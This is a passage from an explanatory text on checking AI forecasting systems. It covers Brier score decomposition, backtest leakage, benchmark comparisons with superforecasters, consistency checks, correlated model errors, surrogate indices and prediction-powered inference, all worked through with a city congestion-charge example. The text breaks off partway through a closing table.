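The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts. If $n_k$ forecasts gave probability $p_k$, the event happened in a share $\bar y_k$ of those cases, and it happened in a share $\bar y$ of all cases, then

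$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

*Resolution* measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. The uncertainty term depends only on the questions, so scores on different sets of questions aren't directly comparable. For the 100 streets, the formula gives 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.18.

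A forecaster who says 30% for every street is perfectly calibrated, has zero resolution and scores 0.21. The council can't use those forecasts to decide which streets need a barrier. Similarly, if 30% of past charges hurt shops, a system could give each of the 1,000 designs a 30% chance of doing so. Those forecasts might well be calibrated, but they wouldn't help in choosing a design.

A less useful forecaster can even be better calibrated. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, because 20% of the front-runners won rather than 10%. But the second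 is clearly more useful and has a better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better).

### Recalibrating past forecasts

In the street example, the system was overconfident, with its high forecasts too high and its low forecasts too low. The simplest correction is to read its future forecasts of 80% as 70% and those of 10% as 20%. On the past forecasts, this removes the miscalibration and lowers the score from 0.18 to 0.17. The resolution stays the same because recalibration adds no information about which streets differ.

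Real systems state many different probabilities, so analysts usually fit a curve through the record, such as

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $p'$ the corrected one. The street data give $a \approx -0.02$ and $b \approx 0.62$. A value of $b$ below 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%, so a stated 95% becomes 86%. With intervals, analysts can divide each past error by half the width of its interval. If they have to go out to 1.5 half-widths to take in 80% of the outcomes, the next 80% intervals should be half as wide again.

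A correction to an AI system's forecasts can easily fit noise. Suppose the system gave each of 20 streets an 80% chance of more traffic, and traffic rose on 14 of them. The true rate could plausibly be between 48% and 86%, so the original 80% may have been right. Analysts should therefore fit the correction on older forecasts and check it on newer ones. They also need to fit and check it again when the system changes or is used on unfamiliar designs.

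### Rare and severe harms

Suppose the system gives each of 100 changes a 0.1% chance of causing some disaster, and none of them does. If the true rate were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no disasters in 100 cases, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The record is therefore compatible with a risk thirty times the stated one. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 cases without a disaster.

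Good calibration on common outcomes doesn't show that a system can predict less common side effects. Over many forecasts, traffic may rise about 70% of the time when the system gives a 70% chance, but the system may still miss how a charge could delay ambulances.

Such errors also have little effect on the Brier score. If the true rate is 3%, a forecaster who says 0.1% has an average penalty only 0.0008 higher than one who says 3%. The *logarithmic score*, which gives a penalty of $-\ln p$ when an event given probability $p$ happens, penalizes these errors much more heavily. When a disaster occurs, the first forecaster's logarithmic penalty is 6.9 and the second's is 3.5, while their Brier penalties are 1.00 and 0.94. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, calibration and the logarithmic score together.

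They also show that an average score can rank the wrong forecaster higher for a council that fears disasters. In their example, half the questions concern events with a 50% chance and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the 50% events scores 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the 50% events scores about 0.10, and ranks higher because lower scores are better. The council can avoid this by scoring severe harms separately, although it will have few of them to score.

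Mistakes in the record are another problem. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, an automated method for looking up answers got 1% to 5% of them wrong. That error rate hardly matters for forecasts about traffic, but it would obscure a harm that occurs once in a thousand cases.

### Forward tests and backtests

In a *forward test*, the system records its forecasts before the outcome exists, so the answer can't leak. The council would have to wait months for the results. In a *backtest*, analysts choose a past date, have the system forecast from that date, and score the forecasts immediately. They could test it on thirty past charges in an afternoon, but the results are valid only if the system has no information about the outcomes. That information can reach it in at least three ways.

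The choice of questions can bias a backtest, because questions are usually included only if their answers are known, and that can give the answers away. For example, someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, which she would have done in 2026. A model given the date of the test, 2025, can rule out yes, because that answer could not be known yet. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, could be answered without forecasting for reasons like this. Questions written from news articles have a different bias, because newspapers seldom report that something didn't happen. On one such set, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of yes-or-no questions right. A backtest on congestion charges could also give answers away. If every city in it has a five-year evaluation, the system can infer that none of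 them scrapped its charge in the first year.

Retrieved pages can also reveal information from after the forecast date. Search engines let users exclude anything published after a given date, but the dates are often wrong. One search that excluded everything after September 2024 returned a page dated that January about a Nobel prize announced in October. Search rankings can reveal later information even when the dates are correct. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute, probably because the search engine's current ranking reflects what became important later. Databases can also contain later information. For example, Enron restated several years of earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original figures. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) therefore calls for strictly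 reconstructing the data as they stood on the forecast date.

Leakage from training data is the hardest kind to prevent, because a model can't unlearn what it was trained on. Developers publish a training cutoff date to warn users about outdated answers, not to guarantee a clean test. One version of GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, answered that it didn't know about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2023. When researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the date of the meeting. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that it could have guessed, since the visit was already being discussed. A model's release date is a safer limit, as long as the developer doesn't later add newer facts to the model's standing instructions.

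### Detecting a model that remembers

The simplest check for whether a model remembers an outcome is to give it only a date and ask what happened afterwards. If it does better than chance, it may remember. But *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), which examines models that read central-bank statements, points out that a model that has never seen the outcome may also beat chance, for example because it has learned that prices usually rise. Another check in the paper compares successive versions of one model, trained on text up to different dates, to see whether each does better on outcomes that its training data could have covered.

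*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) checks whether a model follows an instruction to ignore knowledge from after a given date, which economists often include in backtests. One prompt gives today's date as 15 May 2005, along with the American interest rate, growth and inflation. The model must forecast the interest rate a year later, using no knowledge from after May 2002 except the figures supplied. A second prompt keeps the figures and the restriction but changes today's date to February 2030. A model that follows the instruction would use no specific knowledge of either year, so its two forecasts should be the same.

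The two Bank of Russia economists collected 100 answers to each version for 80 quarters between 2005 and 2025. They tested Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 on interest rates, inflation and growth. All three models failed the test on all three variables, and the gaps between versions were widest around the financial crisis and the pandemic. When the November 2008 figures carried their real date, the models mostly interpreted them as the start of a recession and forecast lower numbers, but when the same figures were dated 2030, their answers put more emphasis on inflation. DeepSeek's explanations often looked like sound reasoning from the figures supplied, so reading them would not have revealed the problem.

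A second test allows models to use information up to the forecast date. The models failed this test too, and there are two possible causes. A model's training data might include what happened after the forecast date, as was apparently the case when Qwen3 explained a forecast from August 2008 by the fall in oil prices later that year. Or the training data might cover the background to 2008 far better than the month in which somebody uses the model. Eliseev and Seleznev call this second problem *context bias*. It would make backtests overstate accuracy even if no outcomes leaked.

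These tests have limits. A model's forecasts may depend on the date itself, and Qwen3's growth forecasts did vary with the month. In most of the cases checked, this effect was smaller than the gap between forecasts for real and fake dates, but it could account for some of the failures. A model could also pass while using forbidden knowledge in both versions. The three models tested were leading open models in 2025, and newer ones might follow the instruction better.

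Many analysts test for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Neither a pass nor a failure shows how much leakage has improved the score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) applied a similar comparison to five leading models, using only questions settled after their cutoffs. Four of the five did significantly better on the older questions and would have looked contaminated, although they couldn't have seen any of the answers. Models legitimately know more about the period just after their cutoff than about later periods, which produces the same pattern as leakage.

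A faint memory is enough to distort a score. If leaked information pulls a forecast a fraction $w$ of the way towards the truth, it removes

$$1-(1-w)^2$$

of the Brier penalty. For example, an honest forecast of 60% for something that happened has a penalty of 0.16. A hint that moves it halfway to certainty, to 80%, cuts the penalty to 0.04, so half the information gives three quarters of the benefit. The inflation is largest for outcomes that surprised people at the time and then received heavy coverage. That is a fair description of a famous unintended consequence, so the best-known cases of side effects are probably the worst ones for a backtest.

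Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to measure the inflation. Real skill should decline gradually as questions move away from the cutoff, so a sudden drop exactly at the cutoff points to leakage. Analysts can also compare the model with an older version whose training data can't include any of the outcomes, provided that both models' real skill changes with time in the same way. Using these methods, the researchers found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that the usual comparison would have flagged. They conclude that a backtest is usable if it includes one of these two comparisons. The council could make the second by also running its thirty cities through an older model, but with so few cities it could detect only severe leakage.

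### Where AI stands

ForecastBench, a public benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores forecasts made before the outcomes are known. Half its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. After adjusting for question difficulty, it reports an index of 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so perfect foresight scores 100 and answering 50% every time scores 50.

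In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had reached parity with superforecasters, people with the best forecasting records. The top system came from the company Cassi AI, and the others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. For the other systems, the figure was 14% to 16%. These results don't establish a difference in accuracy, but they don't rule one out. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

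*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026), a column from October, gives scores of 68.9 for superforecasters and 68.8 for the best AI systems. Ordinary people average 62.8, and language models without special tuning score over 61. The best forecasters do much better than guesswork but are far from certain. Harford notes that someone could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to events that all happen and a 31.1% chance to events that never do.

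The human superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute compares the two by statistical extrapolation. It warns that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time, that many of the confidence intervals overlap, and that the results may change as more questions are settled. It planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026, and the ranking depends on the extrapolation until those results are out.

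Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are normally part of their method. The firm sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in how they compare with AI, but the point is reasonable. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *how well can large language models predict the future* argues instead that the benchmark is unfair to the models, because it compares a single model with a crowd's median forecast, which usually beats most of the crowd's members.

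Having more entries also makes it more likely that one will score well by chance. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey respondent who expected some system to pass the human mark this way if enough of them tried. This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to forecasters instead of designs. Correlated questions increase this risk. Paleka and colleagues explain that a system that assumes one result in a presidential election, and bases all its other forecasts on it, has a fair chance of ranking first.

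### Copied prices

On market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due, so a system could look skilled by copying it. Good Judgment points out that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with published code, calculates the score a forecaster would get by copying the displayed market price. On 11 August 2026, that score was 70.9 on market questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. Of 527 entries with enough settled questions, 442 did significantly worse than the displayed price, and none did significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Both did significantly better than the price if tested on their own, which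 is defensible because other people had singled them out beforehand.

So copying the price probably doesn't explain Cassi's result, but it may explain many of the results below it on the leaderboard. Dominus adds that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, since the superforecasters had the price too.

Dominus also found that a forecaster's published index score can change when nothing about the forecaster has. The superforecasters' score on market questions was 80.3 in April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By August it had dropped to 75.6, although their forecasts were two years old. It dropped because the institute's scale depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is, so scores from different dates are not comparable.

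Testing AI against current human forecasters avoids relying on an outdated human baseline. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of its best human forecasters, called Pros, with a team of the ten best bots on the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score relative to the Pros, where zero means a tie.

| Season | Bots' score against Pros |
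|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last gap is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), though individual Pros still took the top four places in the summer ranking. In a separate open contest, the Metaculus Cup, AI systems finished first, second and fifth in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Tests with different weaknesses now give similar results, so it seems fair to treat the best AI systems as roughly level with the best people on public questions that settle within months.

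### From events to effects

A council wants to know what its charge would change, and a forecaster's skill at predicting events is only indirect evidence that it can predict this. Suppose shop takings vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points for unrelated reasons, and the charge lowers them by 1 point. A forecaster who knows the charge's exact effect but can't foresee the other variation has a mean squared error of 5² = 25. One who thinks the charge does nothing has an error of 25 + 1² = 26. It would take several hundred cities to tell from their scores which forecaster was right about the charge.

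The best systems also benefit from information that the council won't have. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models with and without the market price. According to Dominus, they scored 68.1 on market questions with the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than answering 50% every time. These models lack the research tools of the top entries, so the lower score understates what the best systems can do without a price. There is no market price for the effect of design D on shop takings, so a high score that depends on such prices is weak evidence of how well a system would forecast that effect.

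Some of the skill should carry over, since finding relevant precedents and resisting dramatic stories help with both kinds of question. The direct evidence is mixed: models have done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, but most of the models Vivalt tested on new economic trials gave intervals that contained the actual result about as often as they should have. Her test is closer to the council's problem than ForecastBench is, because it scored forecasts of treatment effects.

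The council could build a record of that kind by testing small measures at random. For example, it could take 100 similar streets, far enough apart that drivers don't just move from one to another, and raise the parking price on a random 50. Within weeks, the difference in traffic between the two groups would give an estimate of the effect. The system would submit its forecast of that difference before the prices changed. After a few dozen such experiments, the council would know whether the system can predict how a price change affects traffic on a street, though a charge on the whole centre could still affect drivers in ways that these experiments don't reveal.

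## Checking forecasts whose outcomes are years away

A parking experiment gives results within weeks, but a shop that loses a tenth of its customers may not close for three years. The council has to decide on its charge before anyone can score a forecast of how many shops the charge will close within five years. Until the five years are up, it can only run partial checks on the forecast, each of which misses some kinds of error.

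### Answers that contradict each other

Suppose an AI system gives a 40% chance that more than 5% of the shops in the zone will close within five years. Asked separately, it gives a 50% chance that more than 10% will. At least one answer is wrong, because if more than 10% close, more than 5% have closed too. The council can check for contradictions like this in a minute, however far away the outcome is.

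Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten checks of this kind. Four of them are:

- an event and its negation, $P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1$;
- a consequence, $P(A) \le P(B)$ if $A$ implies $B$;
- a conditional, $P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$;
- expected evidence, $P(A) = P(A \mid B)\,P(B) + P(A \mid \text{not } B)\,P(\text{not } B)$.

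To measure how badly a set of answers conflicts, they calculate how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting against it. The forecasts $p_i$ serve as opening prices in a market that rewards traders for improving them. A trader who moves a price from $p_i$ to $q_i$ gains $\ln(q_i/p_i)$ if the event happens and $\ln\frac{1-q_i}{1-p_i}$ if it does not. The *arbitrage measure* is the largest profit the trader can guarantee:

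$$V = \max_{q}\;\min_{\omega}\;\sum_i \left[\omega_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i} + (1-\omega_i)\ln\frac{1-q_i}{1-p_i}\right],$$

where $\omega$ runs over the outcomes that are logically possible, with $\omega_i = 1$ if event $i$ happens. For an event with stated probability $a$ and its negation with stated probability $b$, this becomes

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right).$$

If the system gives a 50% chance that many shops will close and a 60% chance that they won't, the trader moves the prices to about 45% and 55% and wins about 0.01 whether or not the shops close. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. The measure penalizes the same gap more heavily when a probability is near 0 or 1. A 1% chance of a disaster and an 89% chance of no disaster also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they score 0.057. That suits rare harms, since a risk of 11% is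 very different from a risk of 1%.

The researchers tested forecasters built on models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using questions with known answers. Forecasters that contradicted themselves more tended to have worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.62 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on questions written from news articles. The correlation was highest for the conditional check, at 0.92 and 0.71. For the negation check, it was 0.60 on the first set but −0.36 on the second, where forecasters that contradicted themselves less were, if anything, less accurate.

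These correlations are less impressive because a general knowledge test also predicted accuracy. The forecasters' error rates on that test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores on the same two sets. Stronger models tend to be better at everything, so consistency may add only a little to what the council could learn from any general ranking of models. The correlations also compare forecasters rather than individual forecasts, so the council can't use them to check whether this particular 40% is right.

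### Why removing the contradictions may not help

The smallest change that makes the two shop forecasts consistent is to set both to 45%. This improves both forecasts if the true chances are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it less accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, using the same numbers for an election.

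Paleka and colleagues corrected GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to make them more consistent. The forecasts improved on the checks the correction targeted, but neither their accuracy nor their results on other checks reliably improved. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a small model on outcomes cut its consistency violations by 15% overall but increased its violations of the negation check by 46%. Models can score much better on simple tests. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two such tests, one of which checks that a model doesn't give Bitcoin a better chance of passing $220,000 than of passing $200,000. A system should therefore be tested with several kinds of check before anyone calls it consistent.

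Yuan and colleagues improved both consistency and accuracy by using the reasoning behind each forecast. They gave GPT-5.1 access to web search and had it forecast each question along with several related ones, such as its negation. A smaller model then read all the answers and the arguments for them, and revised the forecasts. On questions released between May and July 2026, contradictions fell by 82% to 90% and the Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. When the smaller model saw the probabilities without the arguments, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%, so most of the benefit seems to come from pooling the evidence used in the different answers. Averaging ten runs of the original system, which also uses more evidence, improved the score by 6.6%.

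Consistent forecasts aren't necessarily more accurate. In one comparison method, a language model without special training revised the forecasts. The revised forecasts were perfectly consistent, but their Brier score was 4% worse than before.

Forecasts can pass consistency checks and still be inaccurate. Under a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality*, a set of stated probabilities gives a trader no guaranteed profit if and only if some probability distribution fits them all. That distribution need not resemble the real world. For example, a system that gives every harm a 1% chance and its absence a 99% chance always passes the negation check, which tests whether the two probabilities add up to 100%, however likely the harms actually are.

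Confounded forecasts also pass checks for contradictions. In the invented survey of 200 cities, a charge seemed to protect shops even though it had no effect. The forecasts for cities with and without the charge, weighted by the number of cities in each group, still average out to exactly the overall rate, as the expected-evidence check requires. Checking for contradictions, however thorough, would therefore not reveal the mistake.

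### When five models agree

The council could also put its question to five models from different companies, but all five may make the same mistake. If they learned about congestion charges from the same few evaluations, and the evaluators stopped counting closures after two years, the models may agree that about 8% of the shops will close and all miss the shops that close in the third year.

How much the agreement is worth depends on how closely the errors are related. If any two models' errors have correlation $r$, then $N$ models reduce the error of an average only as much as

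$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

independent ones would. With $r = 0$, five models count as five. With $r = 1$, they count as one. As $N$ grows, $N_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/r$, so adding models soon stops helping.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models 529 questions that each called for a rough estimate of a quantity. Errors from different models had a correlation $r$ of 0.59, so thirty such answers are worth 1.65 independent ones, and five are worth about 1.5. When one model answered repeatedly, the correlation was 0.91, and thirty answers were worth only 1.1. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, and averaging their answers cannot correct this.

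Letting the models debate made their agreement more misleading. After three rounds, answers within a team differed by 93% less, but their shared error had hardly changed. A council that wants to use disagreement as a warning should therefore collect the answers before any discussion.

The models in that study were fairly small, but larger ones also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. The wrong answers of more accurate models matched more often, even when the models came from different companies. As models improve, a second model's opinion may therefore become less independent of the first's.

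Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. The 0.77 probably overstates how much the models share mistakes. Spiro calculates each error by subtracting the outcome (0 or 1) from the forecast, so an event that nobody could have foreseen gives every forecaster an error in the same direction. Two forecasters who always answer 50% would have a correlation of 1, even if 50% were the correct probability for every question.

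Shared training text is a likely cause of the overlap, but none of these studies isolates its effect. It can't be the only cause, because conventional COVID-19 models built by separate teams also had overlapping errors. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), combining 28 of these models improved on a simple baseline by 34%. The improvement would have been 97% if their errors had been unbiased and independent.

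Choosing models whose forecasts differ helps somewhat. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar probabilities. The best mixture used four of the five models and depended most on Grok 4, which was only third in accuracy but disagreed more with the others. The study comes from a forecasting firm and uses 113 questions. The researchers chose the best mixture using the same questions on which they report its score, so that score is likely to overstate its accuracy.

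A majority vote among models can discard the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that failed a question gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so the correct answer was often in the minority. Nobody could have known which minority to trust without the answer key. But a council listing possible side effects can keep and investigate an effect that only one model named, because it doesn't have to choose a single answer.

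Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. If one model predicts that 2% of the shops will close and another predicts 15%, at least one is badly wrong, and the analysts can compare the reasons given in each forecast.

### Using early results to predict late ones

Neither of these checks uses any new facts about the city. The council could learn more from an *early indicator*, a short-term measurement that stands in for a long-term outcome. For example, it could measure takings six months into the parking experiment and use them to predict closures after five years.

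The simplest way is to multiply the short-term effect by a conversion factor. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which describes how technology companies test changes to their products, calls this an "autosurrogate". Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed a more general method, the *surrogate index*, which can combine several early indicators. Analysts first use older records to estimate how the late outcome $Y$ depends on the early indicators $S$ and background facts $X$, such as the type of shop:

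$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s, X = x].$$

They then calculate this predicted outcome for every shop in the experiment and compare the two groups:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X) \mid \text{treated}] - \mathbb{E}[\mu(S,X) \mid \text{untreated}].$$

Suppose that in the city's old records, 40% of the shops whose takings fell sharply over six months closed within five years, compared with 20% of the others. In the experiment, takings fall sharply at 30% of the shops on streets with higher parking prices and at 20% of the shops elsewhere. The index predicts that 26% of the shops on the streets with higher prices will close within five years (0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 20%), compared with 24% elsewhere. The council can therefore estimate the effect, two extra closures per hundred shops, four and a half years before it could count the actual closures.

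The method depends on three assumptions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out.

1. *A fair comparison.* The treated and untreated groups must not differ in other ways that matter. Random assignment takes care of this.
2. *Surrogacy.* Once analysts know the early indicators and the background facts, knowing who received the treatment must not help them predict the late outcome. In practice, the treatment has to work entirely through the early indicators.
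3. *Comparability.* The late outcome must depend on the early indicators in the same way in the experiment as in the old records.

Surrogacy fails if the price rise also closes shops without first reducing their takings. For example, landlords might expect decline and stop renewing leases. If that closes another five shops per hundred, the true effect is seven per hundred, but the estimate from the index is still two. The six-month data would not show this error.

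The third assumption can fail if an unmeasured cause affected both takings and closures in the old records. For example, bad management may have reduced many shops' takings and also caused them to close. On the streets with higher prices, takings fall at well-run shops too, and those shops may survive. The index would then predict too many closures. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* develops a version of the method for cases with such hidden causes.

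Researchers can check an index by waiting for the actual outcomes. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared estimates from an index with the revenue that customers had brought in after 18 months. From the second month on, the two were indistinguishable. The index was also useful for decisions, whereas a policy that targeted customers by their revenue in the first one to six months did no detectably better than the company's existing policy. These results are encouraging, but early and late revenue are similar measures, and a shop's revenue over six months is less similar to whether it eventually closes.

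### The CAST trial

An early indicator can hide a fatal side effect, as happened with several drugs that suppress extra, irregular heartbeats. Many patients have these beats after a heart attack, and those who have more of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors prescribed the drugs widely, reasonably guessing that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested the guess. The researchers first gave patients a drug to see whether it suppressed their extra beats. They then randomly assigned the patients whose beats it suppressed to receive either the drug or a placebo. By the early indicator, the drugs had already succeeded in everyone who entered this comparison.

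In 1989 the researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients.

A surrogate index based on earlier patients would have wrongly predicted that the drugs would reduce deaths. The earlier records correctly linked fewer irregular beats with fewer deaths. But the drugs could also trigger a lethal rhythm, so having few irregular beats because of a drug was not the same as having few naturally. The count of irregular beats didn't capture this effect on survival, which violates surrogacy. Better data on heartbeats or a more accurate model of the old records wouldn't have helped. The researchers found the harm because they gave some patients a placebo and counted deaths.

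Shop takings on a high street could mislead a council in a similar way. A shop that is about to close may hold a clearance sale, which raises its takings for a few months. A council that tracked only takings would see this as good news, so it should also track vacancies, lease renewals and opening hours. Each extra indicator covers another way the later outcome could come about, but analysts have to think of that possibility first.

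### Measuring a few streets and predicting the rest

AI predictions can also make a small measurement go further. In *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, analysts predict an outcome everywhere, measure it in a random sample of places, and use the sample to correct the predictions. If $f(X_i)$ is the prediction for street $i$, there are $N$ streets in all, and the analysts measure the outcome $Y_j$ on $n$ of them, the estimate is

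$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(X_i)}_{\text{mean prediction}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(Y_j - f(X_j)\big)}_{\text{mean measured error}}.$$

Suppose a model predicts that takings will fall by an average of 2.0% across 200 streets. Analysts then measure 20 of those streets, chosen at random. The model predicted an average loss of 2.1% for these 20, but the actual average was 3.0%, so its predictions were 0.9 percentage points too low. Adding 0.9 to the original 2.0% gives a corrected estimate of 2.9% for all 200 streets.

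The corrected figure is more precise than the 3.0% the council could have reported without the model. If losses vary between streets with a standard deviation of 4 points, the average of 20 streets has a standard error of 4/√20, or about 0.9 points. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.45 points and a 95% interval from roughly 2.0% to 3.8%. Without the model, the council would have to measure about 80 streets to get the same precision.

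The correction removed the 0.9-point bias, but erratic predictions are a bigger problem. If the model's errors varied by 5 points, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of 1.1, making it less precise than the plain average. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (Ruan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a weakness of existing versions of the method. Analysts can reduce the risk by multiplying every prediction by a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 ignores the model and gives 3.0%, and a weight of 1 gives 2.9%. Analysts can choose the weight by checking how closely the predictions follow the real losses in the sample.

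The 20 streets have to be a random sample. If shopkeepers chose whether to share their accounts and those with the worst losses didn't, the correction would be too small, and no one could tell from the figures. Even a random sample of 20 will usually miss a harm that affects only one street in a hundred.

### Language models in randomised trials

The 2.9% is a loss, and it becomes an effect of the charge only if the analysts know what takings would have been without it. In a randomised trial the untreated group supplies that comparison, and predictions can sharpen it. Let $m_i$ be a prediction of takings on street $i$ that doesn't depend on whether the street got the higher parking price. Analysts subtract it from each result before comparing the two groups:

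$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{treated}} (Y_i - m_i) - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\text{untreated}} (Y_i - m_i).$$

If the model overrates every street by £500, the error cancels out when the groups are compared. If it overrates some streets more than others, random assignment balances those errors between the groups on average, so they add noise but not bias. If it correctly identifies which streets would be busy anyway, the remaining differences between streets are smaller and the estimate is more precise.

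Estimating the effect from real streets avoids the main weakness of simulated participants. Li and Ji found that realistic answers from a model don't guarantee accurate estimates of effects. With this approach, the analysts need only realistic answers from the model.

In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, to predict citations for 1,248 papers from an old trial. In that trial, journals made randomly chosen papers free to read, to see whether other researchers would cite them more. Asking a model for direct predictions tends to fail. In another of their cases, about reoffending, the model predicted that none of 1,003 defendants would be arrested again. For the citation trial, they therefore showed the model two papers at a time, asked which would collect more citations,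 and counted how often each paper was chosen. They asked about every pair twice, once in each order, because the model was slightly more likely to pick whichever came first.

In the best of several settings, precision improved as much as it would have with a sample nearly 50% larger. That narrows a confidence interval by up to 18%, and the computing cost about $70. Much of the gain came from turning the papers' abstracts into numbers that the analysis could use. The papers date from 2007, so the model's training text might have included some of the famous ones. The gain might be smaller in a trial of something new.

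Ruan and colleagues propose a more elaborate estimator, CALM. It removes the part of each prediction that ordinary records such as age already explain, and gives the rest more weight where the model's predictions follow real outcomes more closely. They prove that with enough data the estimate approaches the true effect even if the predictions are biased, and that it is more precise than a standard method that doesn't use the model. When they reanalysed a trial of phone apps for depression, CALM gave narrower intervals than the other methods they tried, and found effects in subgroups, such as Hispanic women, that the others did not find. The subgroup effects need to be confirmed in a second trial, because searching many subgroups turns up false effects as easily as searching many side effects does.

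If 100 streets can give as precise an estimate as nearly 150 would, the council can afford to follow a trial for longer, but it still has to wait five years to count five-year closures. Until then, it can combine the methods, for example by using predictions to make a six-month estimate more precise and a surrogate index to extend it, though the result will only be as good as the index.

### Matching the check to the error

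The four checks catch different errors, so passing one is no reason to skip another.

| Check | When the council gets a result | What it catches | What it misses |
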